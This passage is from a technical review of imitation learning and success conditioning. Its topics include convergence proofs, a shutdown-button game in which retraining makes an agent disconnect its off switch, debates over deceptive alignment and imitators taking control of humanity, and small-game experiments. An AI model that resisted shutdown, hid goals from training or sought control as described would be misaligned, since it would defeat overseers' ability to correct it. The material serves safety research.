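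Retraining also fixes some of the failures in random environments. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' game, after one round of conditioning, the agent is equally likely to choose an action that works 99% of the time and one that works 1% of the time. After a second round, it chooses the better action 99% of the time. In the gambling game, the agent loses 0.17 on average after one round, but gains 0.3 after a second and 0.61 after a third, and its average approaches 1 with further rounds.

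The agent improves slowly when the actions are almost equally good. In Russo's bandit, whose arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by only 1.02. The agent needs 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time.

### The convergence theorem

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning leads to an optimal policy. They assume a game with finitely many situations, actions and steps, a fixed starting point, and a reward of 0 or 1 that depends only on the final situation and action. The original players must take every action with some positive probability in every situation. If $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ rounds, then there is an optimal policy $\pi^*$ for which

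$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) = 0.$$

The theorem concerns exact conditioning, as if each round used unlimited games and a network that matched every frequency.

In a game with a single move, $k$ rounds multiply an action's original probability by its success rate $k$ times,

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, P(R = 1 \mid a)^k,$$

so the odds of any inferior action shrink geometrically. For longer games the argument works backwards. The last move converges first, because how the agent got there doesn't affect it. Once the later moves are nearly optimal, the success rate of each earlier move approaches the best that it can lead to, and the argument for a single move applies again. A Bellman backup passes information from the end of the game in the same order.

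The proof in the appendix contains mistakes, though they don't affect this conclusion. Douglas and colleagues wrongly claim that optimal actions keep their original relative frequencies. Suppose the card game had a third opening card, a spade, that always won, and the recorded players chose the three openings equally often. Spades would win four times as often as diamonds in the first round and equally often from then on, so the agent would end up opening with four spades for every diamond.

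The appendix also identifies the best actions by comparing fixed sequences of moves, which fails when the right move depends on chance. If a player calls a coin after seeing it land, either fixed call wins half the time, so under the stated limit the agent would keep calling as the original players did. But one round of conditioning teaches it to call correctly. The appendix also reverses the KL divergence used in the main text. The reversed divergence stays infinite as long as the agent has any chance of taking a suboptimal action, and the result holds only for the main text's version.

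An earlier proof in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) supports the result. The paper studies an algorithm that fits a new policy to the agent's own actions, weighting each one by the return that followed. An exact update multiplies each action's probability by $Q/V$, as in success conditioning. The policy converges to an optimal one from any start that gives every action a positive probability, though the proof allows the agent to keep shifting between equally good actions. With finitely many situations and actions, the gap to the optimum shrinks geometrically.

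Štrupl and colleagues' main proof requires rewards that are always positive, and an appendix treats rewards of zero. They also show that an increasing but non-linear transformation of the reward can change which policy is optimal. The agent maximises whatever the weights measure. If success means passing a threshold, for example, repeated conditioning maximises the chance of passing it rather than the average return.

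Russo (2026) nevertheless lists whether repeated success conditioning converges as an open question. His results imply that no round makes the policy worse, but he warns that progress could stall, because nothing forces the agent to explore and it may collapse onto a poor policy.

His warning is compatible with the theorems, because real training uses a limited number of games. If players who choose cards by coin flip play ten games, there is a 26% chance that nobody lays three diamonds in any of them. Any winners then opened with a heart, so a model that only counts past moves will never open with a diamond again. Its expected return stays at 0.5 however many rounds follow. A network that generalises might keep some probability on the diamond, but neither theorem covers such networks. Štrupl and colleagues expect them to reach a local optimum at best, meaning a policy that no small change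 improves.

### When retraining becomes reinforcement learning

In each full round, engineers collect games from a fixed policy and train the model until it matches the winners. Russo proves that if they instead take a single training step before collecting new games, the procedure is REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method.

Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $\rho(\pi_\theta)$ for its success rate, and $\ell(\pi_\theta)$ for its average prediction loss on the successful runs of the current policy $\pi_0$. At the current parameters,

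$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{\rho(\pi_0)}\, \nabla_\theta\, \rho(\pi_\theta).$$

The left side is the direction that most reduces the prediction loss, and the right side is the direction that most increases the success rate, scaled up when successes are rare. The two sides are equal because selecting successful runs gives each run a weight of $1/\rho$ if it succeeded and zero if it failed, and REINFORCE weights runs in the same proportions. If 1% of runs succeed, the imitation step is 100 times as large as the REINFORCE step at the same setting.

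The identity holds only for the first training step after each collection of games. If training continues on the same games, the model moves towards the success-conditioned version of the policy that played them, which may be far from optimal. If the agent plays new games before each step, its improvement on later moves keeps changing which earlier moves look good. This is why a policy-gradient learner in the card game eventually returns to the diamond.

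An agent that only learns to predict its own latest successes can therefore be a reinforcement learner, even though its training loss is an ordinary prediction loss. Russo describes REINFORCE as the special case of success conditioning in which the data always come from the current agent. He adds that reusing old games is often more efficient, because playing and grading new ones can take far more resources than extra training steps.

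### The shutdown button over many rounds

One round of success conditioning barely changes how often the agent in the shutdown game disconnects its button. But each round multiplies the odds by the same factor, $1/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance of a shutdown. Starting from players who disconnect the button in 0.1% of games, the odds after $k$ rounds are

$$\frac{1}{999} \left(\frac{1}{1-q}\right)^k.$$

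| Chance of shutdown | Rounds until the agent disconnects in over 50% of games | Rounds until over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 688 | 1,145 |
| 50% | 10 | 17 |
| 90% | 3 | 5 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 |

With a 1% chance of shutdown, the change is hard to notice at first. After 344 rounds, half the number needed for the agent to disconnect in more than 50% of games, it does so in only about 3%. The change is also hard to detect from the agent's success rate, which rises only from about 49.5% to 50% over the whole process because only half of uninterrupted games succeed.

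Starting with players who disconnect the button once in a million games, instead of once in a thousand, only about doubles the number of rounds the agent takes to pass 50%, to 1,375. If the players never disconnect it and the model predicts them exactly, the agent will never learn to do so, however many rounds it goes through. But a trained model usually gives some probability to actions it has never seen, and repeated conditioning amplifies that probability too.

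Limited data can also remove the behaviour by accident. Suppose that each round uses 1,000 successful games and the model copies their frequencies. With a 1% chance of shutdown, disconnecting the button is so rare and its advantage so small that it usually disappears from the sample permanently. A slightly useful gene can die out in the same way, and a standard approximation from population genetics gives a 2% chance that the agent ends up always disconnecting. With 100,000 successful games per round, the chance is about 87%. Deliberate exploration, which Russo suggests as a promising addition to data collection, would prevent such losses, but it would also keep supplying examples of disconnecting.

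Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately preserve delusions and incoherence by choosing training data that leave a powerful model mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. The shutdown game shows that this protection would be fragile. With an even chance of shutdown, the original model leaves the button connected in 99.8% of games when conditioned on success, but after ten rounds of training on its own wins, disconnecting becomes the more common choice.

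## Arguments over whether an imitator could contain a maximiser

The proofs so far describe a predictive model only by the probabilities it gives to actions. Some process inside the network has to compute those probabilities, and several researchers have argued that in a powerful imitator this process could pursue a goal of its own. An agent that had always behaved like a copy of a person might then contain an expected-utility maximiser.

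Most of the debate is about human extinction, where a maximiser and a person would differ most. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that imitators could cause extinction. Five of the six first appeared outside academic papers, including one in a short story and one in a tweet. Cohen and Hutter rewrote each argument as a series of steps and filled in gaps, but they maintain that the originals are no stronger at the points they dispute.

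### A poor imitation of any human

Cohen and Hutter begin by noting that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a bad imitation on both counts, and easy to tell apart from a person. Since an advanced imitator is likely to imitate people well, they argue, anyone who claims that it would cause extinction needs to defend every step in their account of how that would happen.

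They do consider reinforcement learners and other long-term planners dangerous, because developers train these to be as competent as possible rather than human-like. They want regulators to restrict such planners without burdening imitators. Today's assistants would be hard to classify, since most are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove a formal version of the argument that applies to an imitator that asks for help when unsure. If an event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, they prove an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. Nobody can compute that imitator exactly. How closely a trained network copies people, especially in situations unlike its training data, is an empirical question.

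One objection is that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. Recordings of people without such power don't show what they would do with it, and some would surely use it to dominate others. Cohen and Hutter's second premise partly answers this, because even a tyrant usually wants living subjects, but it doesn't rule out a takeover that leaves people alive. Defenders of the argument reply that imitating ordinary people would not give a system such power, and that many imitators existing at the same time would limit one another. Both replies are predictions about how AI will develop, so reasoning about imitation alone can't settle them.

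### Is optimal behaviour simpler than human behaviour?

The best way to reach a goal is simpler to describe than the way people pursue it, because people get tired, follow habits and overlook options. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, based an argument on this difference in 2019. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, an imitator will probably find at some point that the simplest explanation of some recorded actions is that they achieve a goal optimally. In similar situations, it will then pursue that goal optimally instead of as a human would. Optimal pursuit typically means taking control of humanity and using every available resource to guarantee success.

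Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody in the recordings acts that way. An academic may agonise over a paper's wording for hours, but doesn't take over the world to be sure of finishing it. They think the argument relies on two incompatible ideas of competence, since the careful, high-quality work that resembles the recordings isn't dangerous, and seizing total control looks nothing like them.

A simpler explanation starts with more weight, but it soon loses this advantage if it predicts badly. Suppose that the description of optimal behaviour is 50 bits shorter than the description of human behaviour. A predictor that halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit then gives the first description about $10^{15}$ times as much weight as the second. Each time people take an action to which the first assigns a probability of 1% and the second 50%, the advantage shrinks by a factor of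 50, so nine such observations reverse it.

Krueger's argument would be stronger if people happened to act optimally in some kinds of situation. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to fit all the recordings together. It is simpler to suppose that people always act like people than to suppose that they become perfect optimisers in a few special cases. This reply would not apply to a dataset containing only optimal actions, but it is unclear how anyone could build one, because people can't generally recognise which actions are optimal.

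Cohen and Hutter also consider a version of the argument that they do not attribute to Krueger, in which a small change to an accurate description of a person might turn it into a description of a maximiser, and a messy learned system might settle on the wrong one. They respond that training favours explanations that fit the data better, so an advanced algorithm would probably make the small change needed to correct the error. This is a claim about what training does to real networks, and it helps only where the data distinguish the two descriptions. They might not do so if, for example, the recordings are also consistent with human-like planning towards a goal slightly different from the person's own.

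Cohen, Hutter and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor never quite rules out that people will start maximising a simple utility function after some unprecedented event. This result is too weak to support Krueger's argument, which requires the maximising hypothesis to become the imitator's main explanation of what people do. A small probability is enough for the theorem because it concerns a reinforcement learner that looks for high-reward behaviour the predictor has not ruled out.

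Suppose the hypothesis takes 30 extra bits to describe and so keeps a probability of about one in a billion. An imitator that samples its actions from the predictor would act on it in about one run in a billion. A reinforcement learner with a KL allowance of 21 nats could act on it in every run. One can therefore consistently hold that a pure imitator is probably safe and that a reinforcement learner tied to the same imitator may not be. It is an empirical question how many bits the hypothesis would take in a real network, and how strongly real networks favour short descriptions.

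### Does good prediction need an inner agent?

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made an earlier argument about how a predictor manages its own thinking. Predicting people very well sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention and what to think about. In Cohen and Hutter's version, whatever makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and it will take control of humanity and its resources because it recognises that this makes most goals easier to achieve.

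Cohen and Hutter note that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, for which the claim about "most goals" is less plausible. They put more weight on what the inner decision-maker, which they call a subagent, would learn about its own actions. It could assume that its choices affect only the computation that produces the prediction, or that they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both assumptions fit its experience, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before it finished. The narrower assumption is much simpler, so the subagent will probably adopt it and never consider acting on the world.

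One could object that the wider assumption needs nothing extra, because predicting people already requires a good understanding of Earth, which contains the computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that an agent choosing between actions needs to know what would follow from each one, including those it won't take. A description of Earth includes only the actions the subagent takes. The subagent therefore needs an extra rule for inserting an imagined action into its picture of the computer, and the laws of physics don't supply one.

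It is hard to judge how much this would add to a network. One that already represents computers in detail might need only a short addition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expects that understanding its own situation will eventually improve a network's predictions, for instance by helping it to predict other AI systems. The incentive is weak, however, so this understanding may develop later in predictors than in networks with other training goals. Whether a given network has it must be tested empirically.

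Training grades each prediction immediately, which is a separate reason to doubt that an inner agent would try to affect the outside world. Even if a predictor could acquire more computers, doing so would never have benefited it in training. The calculations inside a single prediction do build on one another, and no sharp line separates them from steps taken outside it. But a network that predicts one word at a time has little room between input and output for a long plan.

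The model's incentive would change if developers graded a long passage as a whole, because training would then reward early words partly for their effect on later ones. It would change even more if the model had to explore a building and collect clues before giving its prediction. Both changes would make training more like reinforcement learning.

If people act on a model's prediction, the model can make even a single prediction more accurate by influencing what they do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a model that forecasts a stock's price a year ahead. If people trade on its forecasts, forecasting a fall can cause a sell-off and make the forecast come true. A model that took its own influence into account might choose the forecast most likely to fulfil itself. Training on historical data neither rewards nor penalises this, because the model's predictions never affected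 the data. Whether a trained model does this depends on how it generalises, which only experiments can show.

### Simulating a planner

Yudkowsky argued more directly in a 2023 tweet that a model able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must have the ability to do such reasoning somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, the part with this ability will probably discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and will do so.

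Cohen and Hutter reply that human means-end reasoning is pretty good but a bit lazy, so an imitator has no obvious need for a planner that would use every resource in reach. They also point out that a planner only produces a plan. Given the goal of manufacturing computers, a planner inside the imitator might work out which emails to send and which payments to make, but no computers would be made unless something then carried out those steps.

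A plan could take effect directly if its steps wrote values into the memory of the imitator's own computer. But people don't plan that way, so imitating them would not require the planner to find such plans.

The point about unexecuted plans is weaker for an imitation-based agent, because its program does carry out predicted actions. If the model predicts that a person would send the emails, the program sends them. But the plan is still limited to what that person would think of. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves may need to look ahead, but only to find the move the grandmaster would play, mistakes included. Unlike a grandmaster given more time to think, a model given more computing power would get better at predicting the grandmaster's moves rather than at winning.

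*Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that a good predictor of people will contain the machinery for long-term planning, and warns that further training might repurpose it. For example, if developers use reinforcement learning to make a predictor helpful, the model might at first predict what a very helpful agent would do. Training might then remove most of the computation that predicts the agent and keep only the part that searches for good outcomes.

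The paper describes it as plausible but uncertain that fine-tuned models remain predictors. It suggests mixing ordinary prediction tasks into the later training, or adding a KL penalty, so that the model has to keep its general ability to predict. Whether this prevents repurposing is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the training method.

### A hidden goal that survives training

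In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described what they called deceptive alignment, in which a network with a goal its developers did not intend might behave well during training so that training doesn't alter the goal, then pursue it after deployment. Cohen and Hutter observe that the original examples concern reinforcement learners and that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might happen. But Hubinger and many others think the argument applies to any kind of machine learning, so Cohen and Hutter construct a version for imitators.

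In this version, a subagent in the network controls the output. It recognises that it is in training, and that training will change the network's parameters whenever the output differs from what a human did, so it always outputs the human action. The network fits the recordings as well as an honest imitator would, so comparing outputs with the recordings can't distinguish the two.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that the subagent would understand its situation so well. It exists only to the extent that it helps the network predict, and it can do that without modelling a world that continues after the next parameter update or having beliefs about which part of the world it is. Current planning programs have no beliefs of the second kind, and Cohen and Hutter know of no theoretical limit on how well a planner can perform without them. A subagent with these extra beliefs is more complicated, so training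 is less likely to produce it.

They also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. To output human actions, the network must contain some part that works out what a human would do. During training, the subagent can help only by approving that part's answer, and a component that always approved would do just as well. Training would therefore tend to replace the subagent with something simpler, or turn it into a tool for spotting exceptions.

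The subagent has almost no way to resist being changed by training. Each update changes many parameters at once, while the subagent can only approve the human answer or not. If it approves, the update will probably still alter it somewhat, and if it doesn't, the output gets worse and training changes it more.

The case is less clear if the subagent shares all its parameters with the part that imitates humans. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, it will get worse at identifying artists as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. They expect that the ability to choose whether to imitate will decay in the same way if using it never improves the network's performance. They acknowledge that this depends on the network's design and is "not a knockdown argument".

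The reply works best against a subagent that is active on every input. A goal that stays dormant throughout training has almost no effect on the output, so training puts little pressure on it to change. How fast training weakens such unused mechanisms is an empirical question.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and four colleagues, is also fairly optimistic about predictors, for a different reason. If training favours simple networks, it might produce a deceptive one when the intended goal is much more complicated than some other long-term goal. Satisfying human preferences may be that complicated, because they are hard to specify even with a perfect model of the world. Predicting the next observation is about as simple as any long-term goal, once the network has a good model of the world.

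However, a predictor also needs a representation of how people collected its data to determine which observations to predict in new situations. A deceptive network could instead work out the most useful answer each time, which might make it simpler than the predictor. The paper suggests reducing this difference by making data collection as straightforward as possible. It also suggests that tools for examining a network's internal workings might confirm whether a predictor is deceptive, since good predictions alone cannot.

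### Simulated demons and science fiction

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2016 that a powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting its data. These beings would copy data from important worlds such as ours, then insert well-timed errors that served their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from an important world. They add that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a related concern, that a predictor might infer that a future AI is simulating its data, and so recommends training predictors to assume a fixed, physical source for their data.

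In a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, a model that imitates text starts to treat its recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, then continues the story by taking over the world. Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a takeover of a fictional world but can't write a plan that would succeed in the real one, so an imitator of that author couldn't either. This reply doesn't cover smaller harms, because a story can include crimes that people know how to commit.

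### Human goals in a faithful copy

Other researchers worry that even a faithful imitator of people would act on human goals its developers never chose. People want to stay alive, gain influence and keep their freedom, and they sometimes deceive others to do so. A model that predicts people well has to predict these behaviours too. If a program then carries out the predictions, the agent will pursue the same goals.

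A language model adds a further difficulty because it learns from an enormous range of writers. The text it has received so far determines what sort of person it predicts, and nobody can anticipate every text that users will supply. If the text suggests someone who would resist control, the model may infer the goal of resisting control, even if the text never states it, and write accordingly.

An agent that only imitated people who saw a shutdown button as a threat to their lives would disconnect the button as often as they did, without maximising anything. The argument from inherited goals therefore shows that an agent can resist shutdown without containing a maximiser, but not that an imitator contains one.

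Cohen and Hutter's opening argument could still imply a limit on the damage, since no human has managed to take over the world. But an imitator with human goals might be able to do more than any human. It could draw on the knowledge of many writers, use search programs that no person could match, and run as millions of copies that exchange information quickly. Even an imitator that perfectly imitates a person's next word could have these advantages, because they come from the surrounding software and hardware.

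Finding out whether a particular model acts on human goals requires testing the whole agent, including its tools. Testing it on one kind of prompt would not be enough, because a different prompt might lead the model to predict a different kind of person.

### When the operator asks for more

Pure imitation gives no reason to expect an agent to have abilities beyond those of the people it imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a predictor can go somewhat further. For example, if its operator describes unusually good circumstances for research, it might predict work better than any in its data, because people in those circumstances might produce such work. This becomes dangerous when the operator asks for something people would be very unlikely to produce.

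The paper uses chess to explain why. Someone who found an exceptionally strong game in 1990 would have inferred that excellent human players produced it. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly the work of a computer. Similarly, asking a model for exceptionally good research makes it more likely to predict the output of an AI, and that AI might have harmful goals.

Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that a hostile AI already exists and would fake whatever result the operator asks to see. If people have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the result themselves, seeing it raises the probability of the hostile AI to only about 1%. If they have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability rises to about 91%, and the predictor would mostly be predicting what a hostile AI would write.

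A model could predict what a hostile superintelligence would write even if its training data contained no examples of one, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing. The model does not have to be superhuman either, because even a human-level guess at what that AI would write could be manipulative.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* reports a small piece of evidence that models attribute text to AI systems. GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI and named "an AI writer" as its author at the end. The paper acknowledges that the model was not a pure predictor and that its fine-tuning may have encouraged this answer. How real models explain unlikely requests remains an empirical question, and one article is weak evidence about it.

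Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes that the agent is trying to match a human, so it doesn't cover an accurate predictor that acts like a maximiser because it is predicting one. Such a predictor could act this way without any hidden goal of its own.

One remedy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But if the predictor assigns some probability to a hostile AI already existing and being able to fake evidence of the disaster, no description can reduce the probability of advanced AI below a certain level. Feeding the model's answers back into it makes this problem worse, because a year's research that appears overnight is even harder to attribute to people.

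Splitting a large problem into modest requests avoids that difficulty, but every request carries some risk. If each has an independent 1% chance of making the model predict a hostile AI, we should expect this to happen about once in 100 requests. The risk may not add up this way if the model is already confident about whether hostile AIs exist, because similar requests would then tend to be safe or unsafe together.

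The paper also recommends asking for no more than the model can deliver. Operators could make increasingly demanding requests and stop when the quality of the answers no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious request makes the predictor more likely to attribute the answer to an AI, but doesn't make the answer better. This test doesn't show that the earlier requests were safe. The paper argues that there is essentially no safe way to ask for results beyond what any conceivable human society could produce, because the predictor would almost certainly attribute them to an AI.

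## Experiments with small games, chess and offline learning benchmarks

Several disagreements about imitators depend on what trained networks do. Most of the measurements come from small games and simulated robots, where researchers can compare an imitation-based agent's score with the best possible score, or with the score of a reinforcement learner trained on the same recordings. Offline learning means learning from a fixed set of recordings, without playing any new games.

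### A padlock with a partly hidden code

Douglas and colleagues tested auto-suggestive delusions with a padlock that has 15 on-off switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the padlock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, while the last five change at random. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five.

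When an expert has flipped the last few switches, the padlock is almost certain to open. The model also predicts this after its own flips, although they are guesses. Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the model's prediction that the padlock would open and the true chance. The divergence was 1.386, the value for a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. After they retrained the model on games it had played itself, labelled by whether the padlock really opened, the divergence fell to 0.177.

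Retraining therefore removed most of the delusion, as their proof predicts, but the agent hardly played any better, opening 16.3% of padlocks before retraining and 17.1% afterwards. The unrounded percentages match 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experts' habits explain why the score is so low. An agent that copies them flips each of the last five switches at most once, so it tries at most six of the 32 possible settings of those switches and opens at most 18.75% of padlocks. To do better, it would have to keep trying new settings, which no expert needed to do. Retraining taught the model that its guesses often fail, but its own games presumably contained few examples of a longer search.

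The recordings were still very useful. Douglas and colleagues trained another network on random flips alone, for the same total number of steps, and it opened only 0.05% of padlocks, about as many as blind flipping would.

### Tic-tac-toe

To test predictor-policy incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, had it play against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it on 10,000 of its own games. They did two rounds of play and retraining, and repeated the experiment four times. A win scores 1 and a draw scores 0.5. They again measured incoherence as the KL divergence between the conditioned and unconditioned policies.

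| | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score playing first, unconditioned | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Score playing first, conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Score playing second, conditioned on winning | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Incoherence playing first | 4.48 | 4.05 | 4.63 |
| Incoherence playing second | 6.06 | 5.20 | 5.68 |

The unconditioned model scored surprisingly poorly, below the 0.65 that the first player averages when both players move at random. This is because the training data contain every possible game once. A winning move ends the game, so it appears in only one game from a given position, while a move that lets play continue can appear in many. The model therefore learned to imitate players who tend to pass up a win.

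Conditioning on winning only partly corrects this. Suppose three squares are empty, the agent can win at once by filling one of them, and neither player has any other way to win. The game can finish in five ways, one by the immediate win and two after each of the other moves. The agent wins in three of the five, one for each first move, so when conditioned on winning it takes the immediate win only a third of the time.

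The conditioned model's rise from 0.71 to 0.83 supports the prediction that retraining improves play, although most of the rise came in the first round, and the gain of 0.01 in the second could be chance. If retraining is exact, the unconditioned model should play as the conditioned one did a round earlier. Its score was close after the first round (0.73 compared with 0.71) but fell short after the second (0.77 compared with 0.82).

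In tic-tac-toe, incoherence fell after the first round and rose after the second, and for the agent playing first it ended above its starting value. In the card game, exact conditioning removes nearly all the incoherence in one round. The theorem concerns the limit of many rounds, so the tic-tac-toe result doesn't contradict it, and Douglas and colleagues say they expected greater coherence only in that limit. But two rounds can't confirm that incoherence eventually vanishes in a trained network.

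### Games of luck

Paster and colleagues measured how much luck harms return conditioning. They trained three agents on the same recordings: a Decision Transformer, ESPER and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). ESPER, their own method, conditions on average returns. CQL is a reinforcement learning method that estimates action values and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the recordings. For the Decision Transformer and ESPER, they report the best score over the target returns they tried. The highest possible expected return in each game is 1.

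| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (disputed below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The first game is the one with a safe action and two losing gambles. An agent that conditioned exactly on a return of 1 would average −0.17. The trained network did about as badly, allowing for the large variation in its score between training runs.

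In Connect Four, players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a strong player who makes occasional random moves. In the other half, the player puts every piece in the rightmost column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block it. Suppose the strong player always won and the rightmost-column player won a fifth of the time. A sixth of the winning games would then come from the rightmost-column player. An agent that copied the winners would use that strategy in a sixth of its games and usually lose them. Its average score would be about 0.73, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

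Paster and colleagues report the Decision Transformer's actual score inconsistently. They give 0.8 in their main table but write in the text that its best result was no more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. All of these are well below ESPER's 0.99, but the discrepancy makes it unclear whether return conditioning did better or worse than CQL in this game.

ESPER also changed its play to match its target, much as a maximiser would if its goal changed. In Connect Four, it won every game when the operator asked for a win and lost every game when asked for a loss.

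2048 is a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. In the simplified version, the player wins by building a tile worth 128. The recorded games mix random play with play by a trained reinforcement learner. The Decision Transformer did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them, as one would expect if it was imitating players who won by luck. ESPER's results moved closer to its targets with more data.

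The three methods perform almost equally well when luck plays little part. Paster and colleagues also tested them on nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and running robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline learning tasks. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, the Decision Transformer averages 63, while CQL and ESPER both average 64.

### When good runs are rare

Conditioning can also fail when the environment has no randomness, if the recordings contain too few good runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed this with a point that has to reach a region in the middle of a flat surface. They recorded 100 random walks that tended to drift towards the top right, then scored the same walks under three reward rules.

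The easiest reward rule for the return-conditioned agents gives 1 inside the goal region and gradually less with distance from it. Every walk then carries some information about where the goal is, and the agents did well. A stricter rule gives a reward only inside the goal region, which made the task much harder for them. The third rule surrounds the goal with a ring where the reward is −1. The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal usually lost more on the way than it gained there. Few if any recorded walks had a positive return, and the conditioned agents never learned to achieve one.

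Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) did better than the conditioned agents even under the easiest rule. It is a dynamic programming method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the recordings. A simpler dynamic programming method was sometimes unstable, because the walks left parts of the surface unexplored.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a similar pattern in D4RL, where dynamic programming methods did better on most of the datasets they tried. The margin was widest when a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. The robots in the recorded runs had moved quite randomly, so a good route had to combine pieces of different runs.

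Conditioning did better than dynamic programming when there were only a few good demonstrations. On a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, with data from 25 human demonstrations, the Decision Transformer outperformed the dynamic programming methods, which had too few examples to estimate values reliably. The dynamic programming methods improved with 5,000 expert demonstrations.

### Setting prices from old sales records

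As in the pen task, an imitator outperforms an agent designed to maximise in a pricing problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares seven offline methods on this problem, in which a shop has 30 perishable items to sell in 20 periods. In each period, the shop picks one of ten prices. Demand is random and shifts between four levels, and each unsold item costs $2 at the end. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, so the survey reports each method's earnings as a share of the optimum.

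The methods learned from 500 recorded selling seasons. In most of them, the seller chose prices close to a sensible price for the current level of demand.

| Method | Share of optimal earnings |
|---|---|
| Return conditioning, simple network (RvS) | 97.0% |
| Plain imitation | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| CQL | 92.6% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 92.0% |
| IQL | 91.8% |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 24.7% |

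Fitted Q-iteration is dynamic programming without protection against gaps in the data. It tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated because the recordings contain few or no examples of them, and each backup spreads the error to earlier decisions. The other three value-based methods guard against this in different ways, but this makes them perform somewhat worse when the recorded behaviour is already good.

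The imitators did well mainly because the recorded seller was good. Asking for a high return added almost nothing. In the survey's figures, the Decision Transformer scored slightly below plain imitation, and RvS's lead was smaller than the measurement uncertainty, although the survey describes both return-conditioned methods as slightly better. The operator's target was also about $184, while plain imitation averaged $186, so meeting the target required little change from what the seller usually did.

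In the survey's next test, the recorded seller chose prices entirely at random 90% of the time. RvS and the Decision Transformer fell to 86% of the optimum, behind CQL and IQL, which stayed near 92%. Plain imitation still earned at least 95%. According to the survey, this was because plain imitation recovered the most common price at each level of demand. The seller now chose its preferred price only about one time in eight, but still more often than any other price. A copy that always picks that price should therefore earn more than the seller.

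### Outplaying the imitated players

The same effect can make an imitator better than every player in its training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer to play chess by predicting game transcripts, and it sometimes played better than all of the players in the dataset. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible and tested the explanation experimentally.

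A model that samples at temperature $T$ raises each move's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that every recorded player finds the best move in 60% of positions, but different players go wrong in different positions. In a typical position, 60% of players choose the best move, and 10% choose each of four worse ones. A model that copies these frequencies makes 16 mistakes in a game of 40 moves, just as the players do. With $T = 0.5$, the chance of the best move rises to

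$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2} = 0.9,$$

and the model makes four mistakes per game. With $T = 0.25$, it makes about one mistake in every eight games. In effect, the players vote on each move, and their individual errors are outvoted by the majority's good judgement.

The vote doesn't help when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of players make the same bad move and 40% find the best one, halving the temperature raises the chance of the bad move from 60% to 69%. A strong move that few players find also becomes less likely, however good its results.

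The program plays well this way without comparing outcomes. It could apply the same rule to a model that had never learned who won. The rule would not change how a copy of the coin-flipping card players plays, because they choose each card equally often. It would almost eliminate the good action in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' game with a good and a bad action, where players took the good one only 1% of the time.

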